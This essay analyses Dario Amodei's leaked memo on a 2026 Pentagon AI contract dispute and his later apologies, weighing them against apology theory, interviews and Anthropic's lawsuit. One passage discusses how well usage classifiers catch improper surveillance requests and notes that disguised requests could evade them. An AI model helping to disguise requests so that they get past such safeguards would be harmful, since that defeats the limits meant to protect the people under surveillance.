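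The third premise is easier to attack. A person who asserts something normally vouches for it, which gives other people a reason to believe it. Amodei stopped vouching for the memo when he said it did not reflect his considered views. This is substantial, even though it doesn't make any of the memo's claims false. Scientific journals do something similar when they retract a paper because its data turned out to be unreliable. The conclusion may still be true, but nobody should go on citing the paper as evidence for it. If a hasty memo is like a paper with unreliable data, then Amodei did retract the whole memo, without going through it line by line. The blogger Reece, who had found the memo "in poor taste" and "overly personal", seems to have read the apology this way, since he liked it for helping "to correct the record".

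Amodei cannot have meant that nothing in the memo reflected his considered views, because the memo also contained his opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he restated both positions one paragraph before the apology. He must have meant that some of it didn't. He didn't say which parts, or what his considered view of Altman was, so Altman could not tell whether Amodei still believed the "straight up lies" claim.

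The reply is therefore only partly right. After 5 March it was unfair to quote the memo as Amodei's settled opinion without adding that he had disowned it. But he had not corrected any of its factual claims or withdrawn any of its accusations.

Amodei may have had an honest reason to apologize only for his tone. If he still believed on 5 March that Altman had lied, a retraction would itself have been a lie. He could have said so openly ("I stand by the substance, but I was needlessly insulting"), but that would have restarted the dispute he was trying to calm.

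Amodei may also have had a legal reason for limiting his apology. The philosopher Smith (2013) writes in *Just Apologies* that a full apology can amount to "legal suicide" in a lawsuit because it admits guilt. Anthropic was about to sue the government. Amodei was already arguing that the law did not allow the department to punish a supplier, so it would have been unwise to withdraw his claim that the government had acted out of political dislike, since its lawyers could have quoted the retraction in court. This doesn't explain why he said so little about OpenAI, which Anthropic had announced no plan to sue.

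### What a full apology would contain

Philosophers disagree about how much an apology must contain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* describes a growing consensus that the person apologising must acknowledge that the incident happened and was inappropriate, accept responsibility for it, express regret and remorse, and say they intend not to do anything similar again.

Amodei met the first condition, at least for the tone, and he expressed regret. He accepted responsibility by apologising in his own name, though he also described the circumstances of the day at length. He did not meet the last condition, because he did not promise in the statement to stop writing such posts, or even to be more careful with them.

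Nick Smith's account is the strictest. In *I Was Wrong*, Smith (2008) asks which of the many meanings of an apology a statement conveys, rather than whether it counts as an apology. He calls his ideal a "categorical apology". *Apologies as Remedies, Apologies as Weapons* (Smith, 2017) lists thirteen benchmarks for one, including an agreed record of what happened, acceptance of blame, practical redress, and the right motives and emotions.

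Amodei fully meets Smith's benchmark of standing, which requires the offender to apologise personally, not through a representative, because he wrote the memo and apologised for it under his own name. He falls well short on the factual record because he mentions none of the memo's contents. Smith also wants the offender to deliver the apology to the victim and to treat the victim as someone entitled to a moral conversation. Amodei posted his apology on a company website, in a statement about procurement law, and did not identify a victim.

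Smith's most useful benchmark for this case is that offenders should identify each harm and not apologise for a lesser one, or for what he calls the "wrong wrong". His example is a bishop who faced charges of sexual assault and apparently apologised for breaking his vow of chastity. The memo is far less serious, but it raises the same question. If Amodei accused Altman of lying without good evidence, the main wrong was the accusation, and apologising for the tone does not address it. If Altman did lie, the tone may have been the only thing wrong with that part of the memo, in which case Amodei apologised for the right thing. Judging whether the apology was adequate therefore requires first deciding whether the memo was accurate.

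Smith also prefers "I was wrong" to "I am sorry", because "I am sorry" can express mere displeasure at how things turned out. "I apologize for the tone" falls somewhere between the two, because it admits a fault, but only one of style.

Hardly any public apology would meet all thirteen benchmarks, which Smith himself calls an ideal to aim at. His account also has critics. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *I Was Wrong* suggests that celebrities who apologize evasively usually know what they are leaving out, and that their audiences are seldom fooled. The same review cites the philosopher Richard Joyce, who holds that an apology doesn't need to be sincere to count as one, and that insincere apologies can be socially useful. By that standard, the fair test of Amodei's paragraph is whether it eased tensions.

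### Which parts of an apology persuade people

Psychologists have tested what makes an apology persuasive, which is a separate question from what makes it morally complete. In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (2016), Lewicki, Polin and Lount divided apologies into six components and ran two experiments on a total of 755 people. Participants imagined they were hiring for an accounting department they managed. One applicant had filed a tax return in a previous job that understated a client's capital gains, and apologised when confronted.

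In the first experiment, 333 adults recruited online were told only which components the apology contained (one, three or all six). In the second, 422 undergraduates read an actual apology of one to six sentences. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how effective, credible and adequate the apology was. Apologies with more components scored higher. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by offering to repair the damage, according to the university's summary, *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016). Regret, an explanation and a declaration of repentance roughly tied for third, and a request for forgiveness mattered least.

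Amodei's paragraph clearly contains two of the six components, regret and an explanation, and the explanation is the longest part. His acknowledgement of responsibility is partial. The students in the second experiment read a statement in which the applicant plainly admitted doing wrong and took responsibility for it, and Amodei wrote nothing so direct. He did not offer repair, declare repentance or ask for forgiveness, although asking for forgiveness matters little. By these results, he was weakest on the two components that matter most.

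Half the participants learned that the applicant had filed the wrong return out of ignorance, and the other half that he had done it knowingly. The apology was less effective in the second group, where the fault was a lack of integrity. This may help explain why a line like "does not reflect my careful or considered views" appeals to someone apologising, since it presents the memo as a lapse of care and not a flaw of character.

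These results can't predict how a particular official will react. The participants had nothing at stake and had never met the applicant, while the Pentagon and OpenAI had long histories with Amodei and strong interests of their own. The six components are still a reasonable checklist, because *Apologies and Their Effectiveness in Repairing Trust* (Lewicki, 2020) applied them to real public apologies, including one by the head of the National Football League.

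An experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt is closer to Amodei's situation, because it compared full and partial apologies in a legal dispute. Smith reports that with no apology, 52% of participants were inclined to accept a settlement offer and 43% to reject it. With a full apology, which accepted responsibility, 73% were inclined to accept. With a partial apology, which expressed only sympathy, 35% were inclined to accept and 25% to reject, while the share who were unsure rose to 40%, from 5% with no apology. The partial apology mostly made people hesitate. Amodei's apology was better than the partial one because he admitted a fault, but it left readers similarly unsure about what he was admitting.

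*Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on apologies by high-status people, which the public tends to distrust. The 297 participants read short stories in which someone such as a politician, an athlete or a chief executive had said or done something prejudiced to a person of lower status. In the first of the three studies, an apology raised ratings of the wrongdoer's response by 0.87 points on average, and a concrete act of reparation raised them by 1.30. The comparison is loose, because the memo was not an act of prejudice and Trump and Altman are not people of lower status, but it raises the question of whether Amodei offered anything beyond the apology itself.

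Amodei did not present his promise to supply Claude at nominal cost, which comes in the next paragraph, as making amends, although it would have cost Anthropic money and benefited the department. He justified it by the needs of troops in combat, and he had already promised a smooth handover on 26 February, the day before he wrote the memo. The promise also offered nothing to OpenAI's employees. He could have made amends to them without spending anything by saying that they weren't gullible.

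## Whether the memo was out of date and not his considered view

Amodei gave two reasons on 5 March for not treating the memo as his real opinion. He called it "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation", and he wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Either could be true without the other, since even a carefully considered assessment can go out of date. The first reason depends on what happened between 27 February and 5 March, and the second on what Amodei believed. The best evidence of his beliefs is what he said when he was choosing his words carefully.

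### What changed in six days

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI added wording to its contract to cover personal data bought from data brokers, which Friday's version had not stopped the department from using (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anyone who relied on the memo on 5 March would have misunderstood OpenAI's terms.

Altman had also admitted a mistake, posting on X that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). He added that the issues were "super complex" and called for clear communication. Amodei was probably referring to this when he wrote that even OpenAI had called the deal confusing. Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes another part of Altman's admission in its title. Haste is an innocent explanation for at least some of the statements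 Amodei had called lies.

OpenAI was also lobbying for Anthropic by then. The Decoder reported that on Wednesday 4 March Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's national security policy lead, said the company was "actually working" to get the supply chain risk designation removed. Amodei had written the previous Friday that Altman was trying to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. Whatever Altman intended that night, this was a poor description of what OpenAI was doing five days later.

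The talks had also restarted. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, Amodei kept negotiating with Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just called him a liar. Michael emailed him on 4 March, and the two were still trying to settle the dispute, or at least calm it down, when Hegseth's letter arrived at 8:48 that evening, Washington time.

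The memo was out of date on Tuesday 3 March, when a deal was a real prospect. It is less clear that it was still out of date on Thursday, when Amodei said it was. By then the department had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency had announced that they were dropping Claude. Politico published an interview that day in which Trump said he had fired Anthropic "like dogs". After Amodei's statement appeared, Michael posted that "there is no active @DeptofWar negotiation with @AnthropicAI", Fortune reported. Michael's post does not quite contradict Amodei, who wrote in the past tense that the company "had been having" productive conversations. But it means the situation on the day of the apology looked more like the one in the memo than the one two days before. The main improvement was that Hegseth's letter was much narrower than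 his post.

### Which claims could go out of date

The memo made some claims about things that could change, and these could have gone out of date. It also made claims about past events, which could turn out to be mistaken but couldn't go out of date.

| What Amodei claimed in the memo | Could it expire? | Position on 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had accepted weak terms | Yes | OpenAI had strengthened the terms on surveillance and was still negotiating safeguards |
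| The public was on Anthropic's side, and Claude was second in the App Store | Yes | Claude had since reached first place |
| Hegseth could change the weapons policy on his own | Yes, if the law changed | Still true |
| A model cannot tell whose data it is reading | Only as the technology changes | Nothing had changed in six days |
| The department had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about bulk data | No | A past event, true or false |
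| The administration disliked Anthropic for five "real reasons" | No, as an account of what led to the rupture | Amodei had not corrected it |
| Altman had told "straight up lies" | No | Amodei had not corrected it |

The claims that caused the most offence are in the last two rows, and six days could not have made them out of date. If Altman lied on Thursday and Friday, that was still true the following week. If the administration resented the lack of donations in February, a friendlier meeting in March would not change why the relationship had broken down.

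Amodei may have been using "out-of-date" loosely, to mean that he had learned more since, which would be a better excuse. On Saturday, for example, OpenAI published its claim that it had told the government not to designate Anthropic and had asked it to try to resolve the dispute. Amodei may not have known this when he wrote the memo, and a fair-minded person who learned it later might have concluded that Altman was less hostile than he had seemed. But Amodei said only that the assessment was old, not that he had learned anything about Altman. This let him distance himself from the accusation without deciding whether it was true.

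### Whether he wrote it "within a few hours"

Amodei also said that he had written the memo "within a few hours" of Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the OpenAI announcement. He noted in the memo that Claude was second in Apple's App Store, which helps date it. Apptopia (2026), which tracks app downloads, found that Claude first reached number one in the United States on Saturday 28 February. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Claude App Store Surge*, a weaker source, puts Claude fourth on Thursday and first by Saturday evening.

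Second place therefore fits a memo written on Friday night and rules out 4 March, the later date some reports gave. It would also fit Saturday morning, but the District Court dated the memo to 27 February, which rules that out if the court was right.

Of the three announcements, "a few hours" is accurate for OpenAI's but somewhat short for Trump's. Altman announced his deal late on Friday, and the memo discusses it, so Amodei must have finished writing after that. By then, about six hours had probably passed since Trump's post at 3:47 p.m. Washington time. If Amodei was in California and sent the memo before midnight there, he sent it within roughly five hours of OpenAI's announcement.

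He wrote the 1,600-word memo quickly, but he had already thought through some of its arguments. He had published his worry about purchased data the day before, and Anthropic had spent months negotiating over what contracts and safeguards could enforce. But he had known about that night's deal for a few hours at most when he guessed why Altman had signed it.

### The same Friday, on television

Amodei gave CBS News a long interview on the same day, soon after Trump's order, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026). The transcript in The Singju Post (2026) shows he already knew about Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned OpenAI's deal, so they probably spoke before Altman announced it.

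The interviewer asked whether ideology had driven the government's decision. Amodei answered, "I can't speak for what other parties are doing". In the memo, probably written only hours later, he listed five "real reasons" the other parties disliked his company.

He also told CBS that Anthropic had been "studiously even-handed". He had attended an event with Trump in Pennsylvania about energy for AI, and had told the president he agreed with many aspects of what he was doing. Anthropic had joined a pledge on using AI in health and agreed with much of the administration's AI Action Plan. Near the end he said, "I don't want to make this about this particular administration."

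These answers don't strictly contradict the memo, since a company can be even-handed and still suffer for not flattering the president. But a viewer who heard only the interview would have been surprised to learn that Amodei blamed the dispute partly on donations and "dictator-style praise".

Much of the rest of the memo closely matches his CBS interview. In it, Amodei repeated his worry about purchased data and gave "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate" as an example of the phrases that had spoiled the department's compromise wording. When the interviewer pressed him on whether the government was abusing its power, he called its actions "retaliatory and punitive" and said he didn't know what else to call them. He was willing to say on national television that the government was punishing Anthropic, but not that it was doing so because he hadn't praised Trump.

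The interview may have given his considered view, and the memo may have been what he wrote late at night after one more piece of bad news. Or he may have believed everything in the memo and been too prudent to say it on camera. A chief executive who is tactful in public and blunt with his staff would produce the same difference between interview and memo.

The timing makes the first reading harder to accept for the paragraph about Trump. Amodei said on 5 March that three shocks had come at once, but two of them had already happened when he spoke calmly to CBS. Only OpenAI's deal was new, which could explain why he lost his temper with Altman. The deal is a less obvious reason for new thoughts about Trump's appetite for praise, though it did invite a comparison between the two companies. OpenAI's leaders had given money and compliments, and OpenAI got a contract on the night the government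 blacklisted Anthropic.

### A softer line before the leak

Amodei made his conciliatory remarks at the Morgan Stanley conference on Tuesday 3 March, the day before the memo leaked. He also promised there that "we're going to try our very best" to resolve the dispute, The Information reported. Two days later, in the statement containing his apology, he repeated his line about having more in common than differences almost word for word.

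Amodei had adopted the friendly tone while the memo was still secret, so he didn't invent it on 5 March because the memo had embarrassed him. This is good evidence that his position had changed since he wrote the memo, at least on how he wanted to deal with the department.

What he said to investors is weaker evidence of what he believed. Anthropic's own backers were worried, so he had good reason to sound friendly. He had been talking to Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, and one person briefed on the investors' concerns told Reuters that Anthropic had "an ego and diplomacy problem", according to The Decoder. He could also have wanted a deal with officials while thinking that they disliked him for bad reasons.

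### The lawsuit and the memo

Anthropic sued the government on 9 March, four days after the apology. It alleged that officials had violated its First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its views on AI safety and on the limits of its own models. The complaint is far more measured than the memo, but its central accusation is similar.

Anthropic supported its claim mainly by quoting officials. One told reporters in February that the problem with Amodei was that "with him, it's ideological". Another, whose job is to assess supply chain risks, said there was "no evidence of supply-chain risk" from Anthropic's model and that ideology was behind Hegseth's order. Anthropic also quoted Trump saying he had fired the company "because they shouldn't have done that".

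It is tempting to infer that Amodei still believed what he had written in the memo:

1. In the memo, he claimed that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had supported AI regulation, spoken openly about AI policy and kept its red lines.
2. In the complaint, his company claimed that the government had punished it for its views on much the same subjects.
3. A chief executive would be unlikely to let his company make such a serious accusation in court if he had stopped believing it.
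4. So he still believed this part of the memo on 9 March.

The argument is sound, though limited, and the CBS interview strengthens it, because Amodei called the government's actions retaliatory there before he wrote the memo. He still held that view when he wrote the memo and afterward. When he wrote that the memo did not reflect his considered views, he can't have meant that he no longer thought the government was punishing Anthropic for disagreeing with it.

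But the conclusion covers only three of his five reasons. The other two, that Anthropic had not donated to Trump and had not given him "dictator-style praise", do not appear in the complaint's account of the facts. Anthropic did not need them, because it could win a retaliation claim without showing that the government would have treated a donor better. It had to show, roughly, that the constitution protected what it had said, that the government had done something harsh enough to deter others from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for doing it.

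The complaint's omission of those two reasons doesn't prove that Amodei had given them up. Lawyers leave out what they can't prove, and Anthropic had no quotation from an official complaining about donations. Telling a judge that the president wanted flattery would also have annoyed the White House for little legal gain. The complaint is therefore strong evidence that Amodei stood by the broad accusation, but it provides almost no evidence of whether he still believed the two remarks that had caused the trouble.

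The donations theory is the most likely of the five to have been written in haste. Anthropic noted in the complaint that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements similar to its own in July 2025, with the same ceiling. Altman had given to Trump's inauguration fund, yet OpenAI's agreement was no larger than the one Anthropic got without a donation. Amodei would have had to address this if he had been arguing carefully.

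Both documents may also be wrong about the motive. An official quoted in the complaint said the department was responding to Anthropic's "behavior" in the negotiations. Trump's "that" could also refer to the company's refusal to sign rather than anything it had said. If so, the government was punishing a supplier for negotiating hard. This may still have been unlawful, but it would not have been about speech, regulation or praise.

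### What he has said about OpenAI since

Amodei spoke more gently of OpenAI in the Economist interview that followed the apology, but by June he was severe again. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened when he left OpenAI. He replied that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave. He said it is hard to stay when you feel that people's values are not what they claim, and when you see "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty".

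Chang then asked how the public could trust the leaders of AI companies to cooperate when he and Altman couldn't hold hands on a stage. Amodei said some people in the industry were more trustworthy than others, and the trustworthy ones should force the rest to adopt the same standards. He praised Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, as someone he had known for 15 years and collaborated with. Because the question was about Altman, the answer implied that Altman was one of the untrustworthy ones, though Amodei did not name him. He added that some companies "grudgingly do the right thing while trying to pretend they're doing something different".

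This is close to what he had written in February, when he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are". It is also an old opinion by his own account, because he was explaining why he left OpenAI, which he did before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. An opinion held for more than five years and repeated in a planned interview is a considered view by any ordinary standard. It may be unfair to Altman, but Amodei did not form it under pressure on 27 February.

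That answer was not about the Pentagon deal, however. Amodei could think Altman generally dishonest and still regret accusing him of particular lies. His June remarks show that the general distrust in the memo was real, but not whether he would still defend "straight up lies" as a description of what Altman said that week.

Taken with the interview and the lawsuit, they suggest that the apology's fifth sentence was true of less of the memo than a reader would assume. Amodei had made most of the memo's points before or would make them again. The excuse is most believable for the two remarks about Trump's favour, the theory that Altman was plotting to get Anthropic punished, and the insult to OpenAI's staff.

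### How his claims about OpenAI's safeguards have fared

If Amodei's criticism of OpenAI's deal was correct, it matters less whether he had considered it carefully. The first evidence came on 2 March and partly supported him. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it was "confident" that the department could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and that its contract made this explicit. It then added the missing words about commercially acquired data. OpenAI presented the change as clarifying its principles, but it would not have needed the change if the contract had already covered purchased data.

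OpenAI had criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies, but when the public objected, it changed the contract. The exact wording would have mattered less if classifiers could reliably recognise a database of Americans' movements. The change also fits Amodei's view that technical safeguards aren't enough on their own, although OpenAI had never said they were.

Like the lawyers who spoke to the Financial Times, Tech Policy Press doubted that the new wording was enough. It argued that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could "dramatically undercut" the wording's value. For example, an agency looking for foreign smugglers might buy the location records of every phone near a stretch of border, where most of the phones belong to Americans who live there. The agency could say that it is deliberately tracking the smugglers and that everyone else is in the data by accident,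 even though the model has processed all of their movements. Whether the clause forbids this depends on who interprets it.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies may protect people more than the clause does. It would keep OpenAI's models away from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' phone locations. But OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" the exclusion, and neither of the two new clauses OpenAI published mentions intelligence agencies. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions about what it would be willing to do for the government.

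None of this tests the most quotable claim in the memo, that such safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". A proper test would send the system many improper requests, some open about their purpose and some disguised, and count how many it stopped. Even then, the result would depend on the customer. Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of the open requests and 10% of the disguised ones. They would stop just over half of all improper requests if half were open, but only about 21% if one in eight were. Amodei's figure could be about right for a department trying to get round the rules and far too low for one whose analysts were merely careless. Outsiders can't run this test because this customer uses OpenAI's models on a classified network.

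Later events have not settled the matter in Amodei's favour, although some commentators think they have. Robo Rhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake* argues that the Pentagon's AI contracts of 1 May 2026 "confirmed everything the memo predicted", which is much too strong. The contracts can show what terms the department insists on and which companies accept them, but not whether a classifier works, whether Altman lied in February or whether Trump minded the lack of a donation.

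The contracts would be weak evidence even about the department's motives. Hegseth's order of 9 January had given officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so contracts signed in May would probably contain the clause whether or not Amodei was right about why the administration disliked him. If several companies accepted it, that would fit the department's explanation at least as well as his, because the department had said all along that it wanted the same terms from everyone.

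## The Economist interview and the "disorienting" day

Amodei apologized a second time in a filmed interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. A clip was out by Friday 6 March, the day after his written statement. "I want to completely apologize for this memo," he said, according to The Times of India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei seems to have taken 6 days to realise*. By NDTV's account, he added that it was not a very "considered or refined" version of his thinking.

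Amodei described the leaked text as an unpolished Slack message in the informal style he uses with employees, rather than a considered memo, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026). The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo* quotes the word "casual", which does not appear in the written statement and so probably comes from the interview.

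"Slack message" is accurate but understates the scale of the memo. Amodei sent 1,600 words to the whole company, more than 2,000 people, as The Decoder reported. The memo's informality shows how little he polished the text, but not whether he meant it, since people are often franker when they write casually. Internal messages can also be fit for outsiders. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Altman wrote to his own staff about the same deal that week, and how his memo appeared on social media as part of OpenAI's public explanation.

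The phrase "considered or refined" also differs a little from the written apology, in which Amodei said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". If NDTV's paraphrase is faithful, he came closer in the interview to admitting that the memo was a rough draft of what he thought, because calling it unrefined implies that it was still a version of his thinking.

### Which "first interview" it was

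NDTV calls the Economist interview Amodei's first after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That is right only counting from the formal designation, which reached the company on the evening of 4 March. Amodei had already spoken to CBS hours after Hegseth announced the designation on X on 27 February. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says Anthropic has not "received any formal information whatsoever" and has seen only posts by Trump and Hegseth.

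Amodei had discussed the dispute on camera with CBS a week earlier, but the Economist interview was his first since the letters arrived. It also let him answer questions about the memo, which he had probably not yet written when he spoke to CBS.

NDTV also says that Amodei sent the memo hours before he received the notice, which would date it to 4 March. Other outlets made the same mistake. That date would ruin his defence that he was reacting to the shock of the previous Friday, because he would have had five days to calm down.

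### What "disorienting" described

Reports of the interview differ on what Amodei called disorienting. NDTV applies the word to "the crisis", which could mean the whole dispute. The Times of India uses the phrase "the most disorienting time" in Anthropic's history for the events of 27 February. TBPN Digest, which summarises the clip, says he was describing that Friday.

The "disorienting" day was probably the Friday. Two of the three reports support this reading, and NDTV's wording is loose enough to allow it. Amodei also went on to list three events from that day, the same ones he listed in his written apology: Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Pentagon's deal with another AI company.

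The narrower meaning gives him a better defence, because a single bewildering day could explain why he wrote something that night that he would not have written on another. If the whole crisis had disoriented him, his composure on CBS that Friday and at the investors' conference on Tuesday would be hard to explain.

"Disorienting" also suggests confusion, which "difficult", his word for the day in the written apology, does not. The written apology mainly accounted for harsh language, but confusion could also account for errors of judgement, such as a mistaken theory about why Altman signed his deal. Amodei does not seem to have named any such error.

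### Explanation, excuse and justification

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish between explaining, excusing and justifying an act by its circumstances. To explain an act is to give its causes, leaving open whether it was wrong. To excuse it is to accept that it was wrong but claim that the person deserves less blame, or none. To justify it is to accept responsibility but deny that it was wrong, given the circumstances.

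Suppose a waiter gets three pieces of bad news in one shift. The owner cuts his hours, his landlord raises the rent, and a colleague gets the promotion he wanted. In front of the whole kitchen, he calls the colleague a liar who flattered the boss to get the job. The next day he might say:

- "I'd just heard about my hours, my rent and your promotion." This is an explanation.
- "I was so rattled that I wasn't thinking straight, and I shouldn't have said it." This is an excuse.
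- "You did lie, and the others needed to know." This is a justification.

Amodei was offering an excuse. He listed causes, as in an explanation, but he did so while apologising, which concedes that something was wrong. The excuse can only have been partial, because a person who is not to blame at all has little to apologise for. He did not justify the memo by saying that he had been right to send it.

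Others came closer than Amodei did to justifying the memo. In *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling*, Newcomer, Weber and colleagues (2026) wrote, "Of course, what Dario Amodei said was true. It was just terrible timing." They argued that chief executives court Trump because they see it as necessary for doing business in America, so Amodei was right that Anthropic had suffered for not doing so.

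That is only half a justification, even if they are right about Trump. The waiter's colleague may really have lied, and it could still be wrong to shout about it in the kitchen. Amodei also needed a good reason to say these things to 2,000 people that night. Arguably he had one, because his employees had just watched a competitor accept a contract much like the one their own company had refused, with serious consequences, and they needed to know why. That could justify most of what he wrote about contracts and safeguards, but not calling OpenAI's staff gullible.

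Amodei could hardly have argued this while trying to placate the administration, because he would have been defending the memo again. But his excuse creates a problem for people who agree with the memo, because the more disoriented he was, the less reliable his claims are as evidence about Altman's or Trump's motives. Newcomer and colleagues can still argue that the memo was true, but they have to do it without relying on his judgement.

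### How good the excuse is

Anger is a better excuse for an outburst than for a long piece of writing. The waiter can shout before he has time to think, but if he goes home and writes 1,600 words to everyone who works for the restaurant chain, the typing alone takes about 40 minutes at 40 words a minute. He could stop at any point, or leave the letter until morning. Anger is still a partial excuse, because people can stay angry for an hour, and writing about a grievance can make them angrier.

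The memo sounds certain rather than confused. In a passage reproduced by Newcomer and colleagues, Amodei wrote "I absolutely swear to you" that literally everyone at the department, at Palantir and among Anthropic's own political consultants had assumed that the problem was how to satisfy employees. But a disoriented person may seize on a simple story and become very sure of it. Disorientation could therefore excuse some of the memo's certainty better than it excuses the insults. Yet Amodei seems to have regretted the insults, and he did not apologise for the certainty.

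His behaviour earlier that evening counts against him more. After two of the three blows, he told CBS "we don't take offense here" and predicted that Anthropic would be fine. He evidently could control what he said when he knew the public was listening, so he could not easily claim that he was too rattled to hold back in the memo. He seems to have relaxed among people he trusted, which is understandable, but it makes the audience a large part of the explanation.

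Amodei's remark about his informal style supports the same conclusion, and it fits poorly with attributing the memo's tone to a disorienting day. If he usually writes to employees like this, as Albergotti also reported, the memo was in character, and the events of that Friday aren't needed to explain it.

The two accounts can be combined. Habit would explain why Amodei wrote at length, unguardedly and to everyone, and the events of the day would explain the venom. The message about Gulf investment that leaked in 2025 gives this some support, though one message is thin evidence. It was embarrassingly frank, but its best-known lines were about Anthropic's own compromises and did not insult a competitor. If this is roughly right, the habit matters more for the future, because Amodei could promise to stop writing to 2,000 people as if they were a few close colleagues, whereas he can't promise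 that Anthropic will have no more days like 27 February.

### The spoken and written apologies compared

Amodei's spoken apology was broader than his written one, which began by apologising for "a post" and then narrowed this to "the tone of the post". On film he apologised "completely" for "this memo". In the terms of the head teacher's example, he had moved from tone towards content, and he seemed to regret writing the memo at all. This was still not a retraction, because a person can completely regret sending a message he believes to be true.

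NDTV goes further, saying that he apologised for how he had handled the negotiations with the Pentagon. That would be a much bigger concession, since Anthropic's case was that it had negotiated in good faith and the department had punished it for disagreeing. But he expresses no regret about the negotiations in NDTV's quotations, which all concern the memo or the dispute's next steps, so the outlet probably summarised him loosely.

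He was also clearer about whom he was addressing than in the written apology, which named no addressee. When the interviewer asked whether he would apologise to Trump, he replied, in NDTV's version, "I've apologised to the people that I'm talking to", and added, "I'm happy to speak to others within the administration as well." So he had already apologised privately to some officials, who TBPN Digest says were at the Department of War.

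Amodei did not answer directly. He offered to speak to "others within the administration", who could include the president, but did not quite offer to apologise to them. This let him avoid both promising a personal apology to a man he was about to take to court and insulting him again by refusing. It also left the president, the target of the "dictator-style praise", without an apology of his own.

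The Times of India quotes him as saying "talked to within the government", in the past tense. This small difference matters because Emil Michael had just announced that the department was not negotiating with Anthropic. "I'm talking to" would suggest that some contact continued, while "talked to" would be consistent with the talks having ended.

Amodei was more generous toward OpenAI in the interview than in the statement. NDTV reports that he said the company may have "improved" the terms of its contract since he wrote the memo, and that he hoped they could find common ground. He was presumably referring to the surveillance wording OpenAI had added on Monday.

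This was a real change of emphasis, because the memo had treated the deal as theatre and Amodei was now crediting OpenAI with improving it. But he was not retracting his original criticism, since saying that a contract has improved implies that it used to be worse. The remark also concerned the contract and not Altman's honesty, so it did not withdraw the accusation of "straight up lies".

In the filmed apology, according to TBPN Digest, Amodei did not name OpenAI but spoke of another AI model provider, and recalled that it had later described its own deal as opportunistic. In the written statement he had used a milder word, "confusing". Both words go back to Altman's admissions that week, but "opportunistic" is more damaging because it concerns OpenAI's motives. Amodei therefore repeated a competitor's damaging admission while apologising for attacking it.

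### An apology and a lawsuit

Amodei told The Economist that Anthropic was doing "everything we can to de-escalate". He also said the company would challenge the designation in court to avoid a "chilling" effect on its business.

Amodei could apologise for his memo and still sue over the government's action, and the government could not make that action lawful by pointing to the memo. He had already told CBS that he would challenge any formal action once it arrived.

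Announcing the suit may have made Amodei's apology a little more credible. If he had apologized without mentioning it, he would have seemed to be offering contrition in exchange for a lighter penalty. By promising to sue anyway, he gave up some of what an apology might have gained him. But he still had plenty to gain from calming the administration, since a court case would take months and customers were already worried.

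Amodei saw legislation as the long-term answer to the dispute. He had told CBS, "I think Congress needs to act here," and that it was not tenable for a private company and the Pentagon to keep arguing about such limits. He wanted Congress to consider the government's purchases of bulk data and set some guardrails that would not stop the country from defeating its adversaries.

This let him be conciliatory without giving in. He could accept that Anthropic should not permanently set the rules for the military, and apologise to officials for insulting them, while keeping both exceptions until Congress decided, which he expected to take a long time. He had told CBS, "We're not gonna move on those red lines", and the written apology a week later did not change either exception.

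## To whom the apology was owed and how it was received

Amodei did not say in his written apology whom he was apologising to, and on film he said only that he had apologised to the officials he was dealing with. The New York Sun described it in its headline as an apology to the administration. Trump and his officials had a grievance, but so did Altman, whom Amodei had called a liar, and OpenAI's staff, whom he had called gullible. The leak also made trouble for Anthropic's own employees and investors, though he had not insulted them.

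Some of the commentators who disagreed about Amodei's apology were asking whether he owed it, and others were asking whether it would help. Someone can have a good reason to apologise without owing an apology. For example, a tenant who tells a friend that his landlord is a miser might apologise to keep his flat after the landlord hears about it, even if the landlord really is a miser.

### The president and the Department of War

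Trump could complain about the phrase "dictator-style praise" and the suggestion that donations buy his favour. The department's officials had a different grievance, because in the longer passage printed by The Daily Beast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had refused to collude "with them" in safety theatre "for the benefit of employees". "Them" means the department and the administration, so he was implying that officials had helped to stage a pretence of safety for OpenAI's workers.

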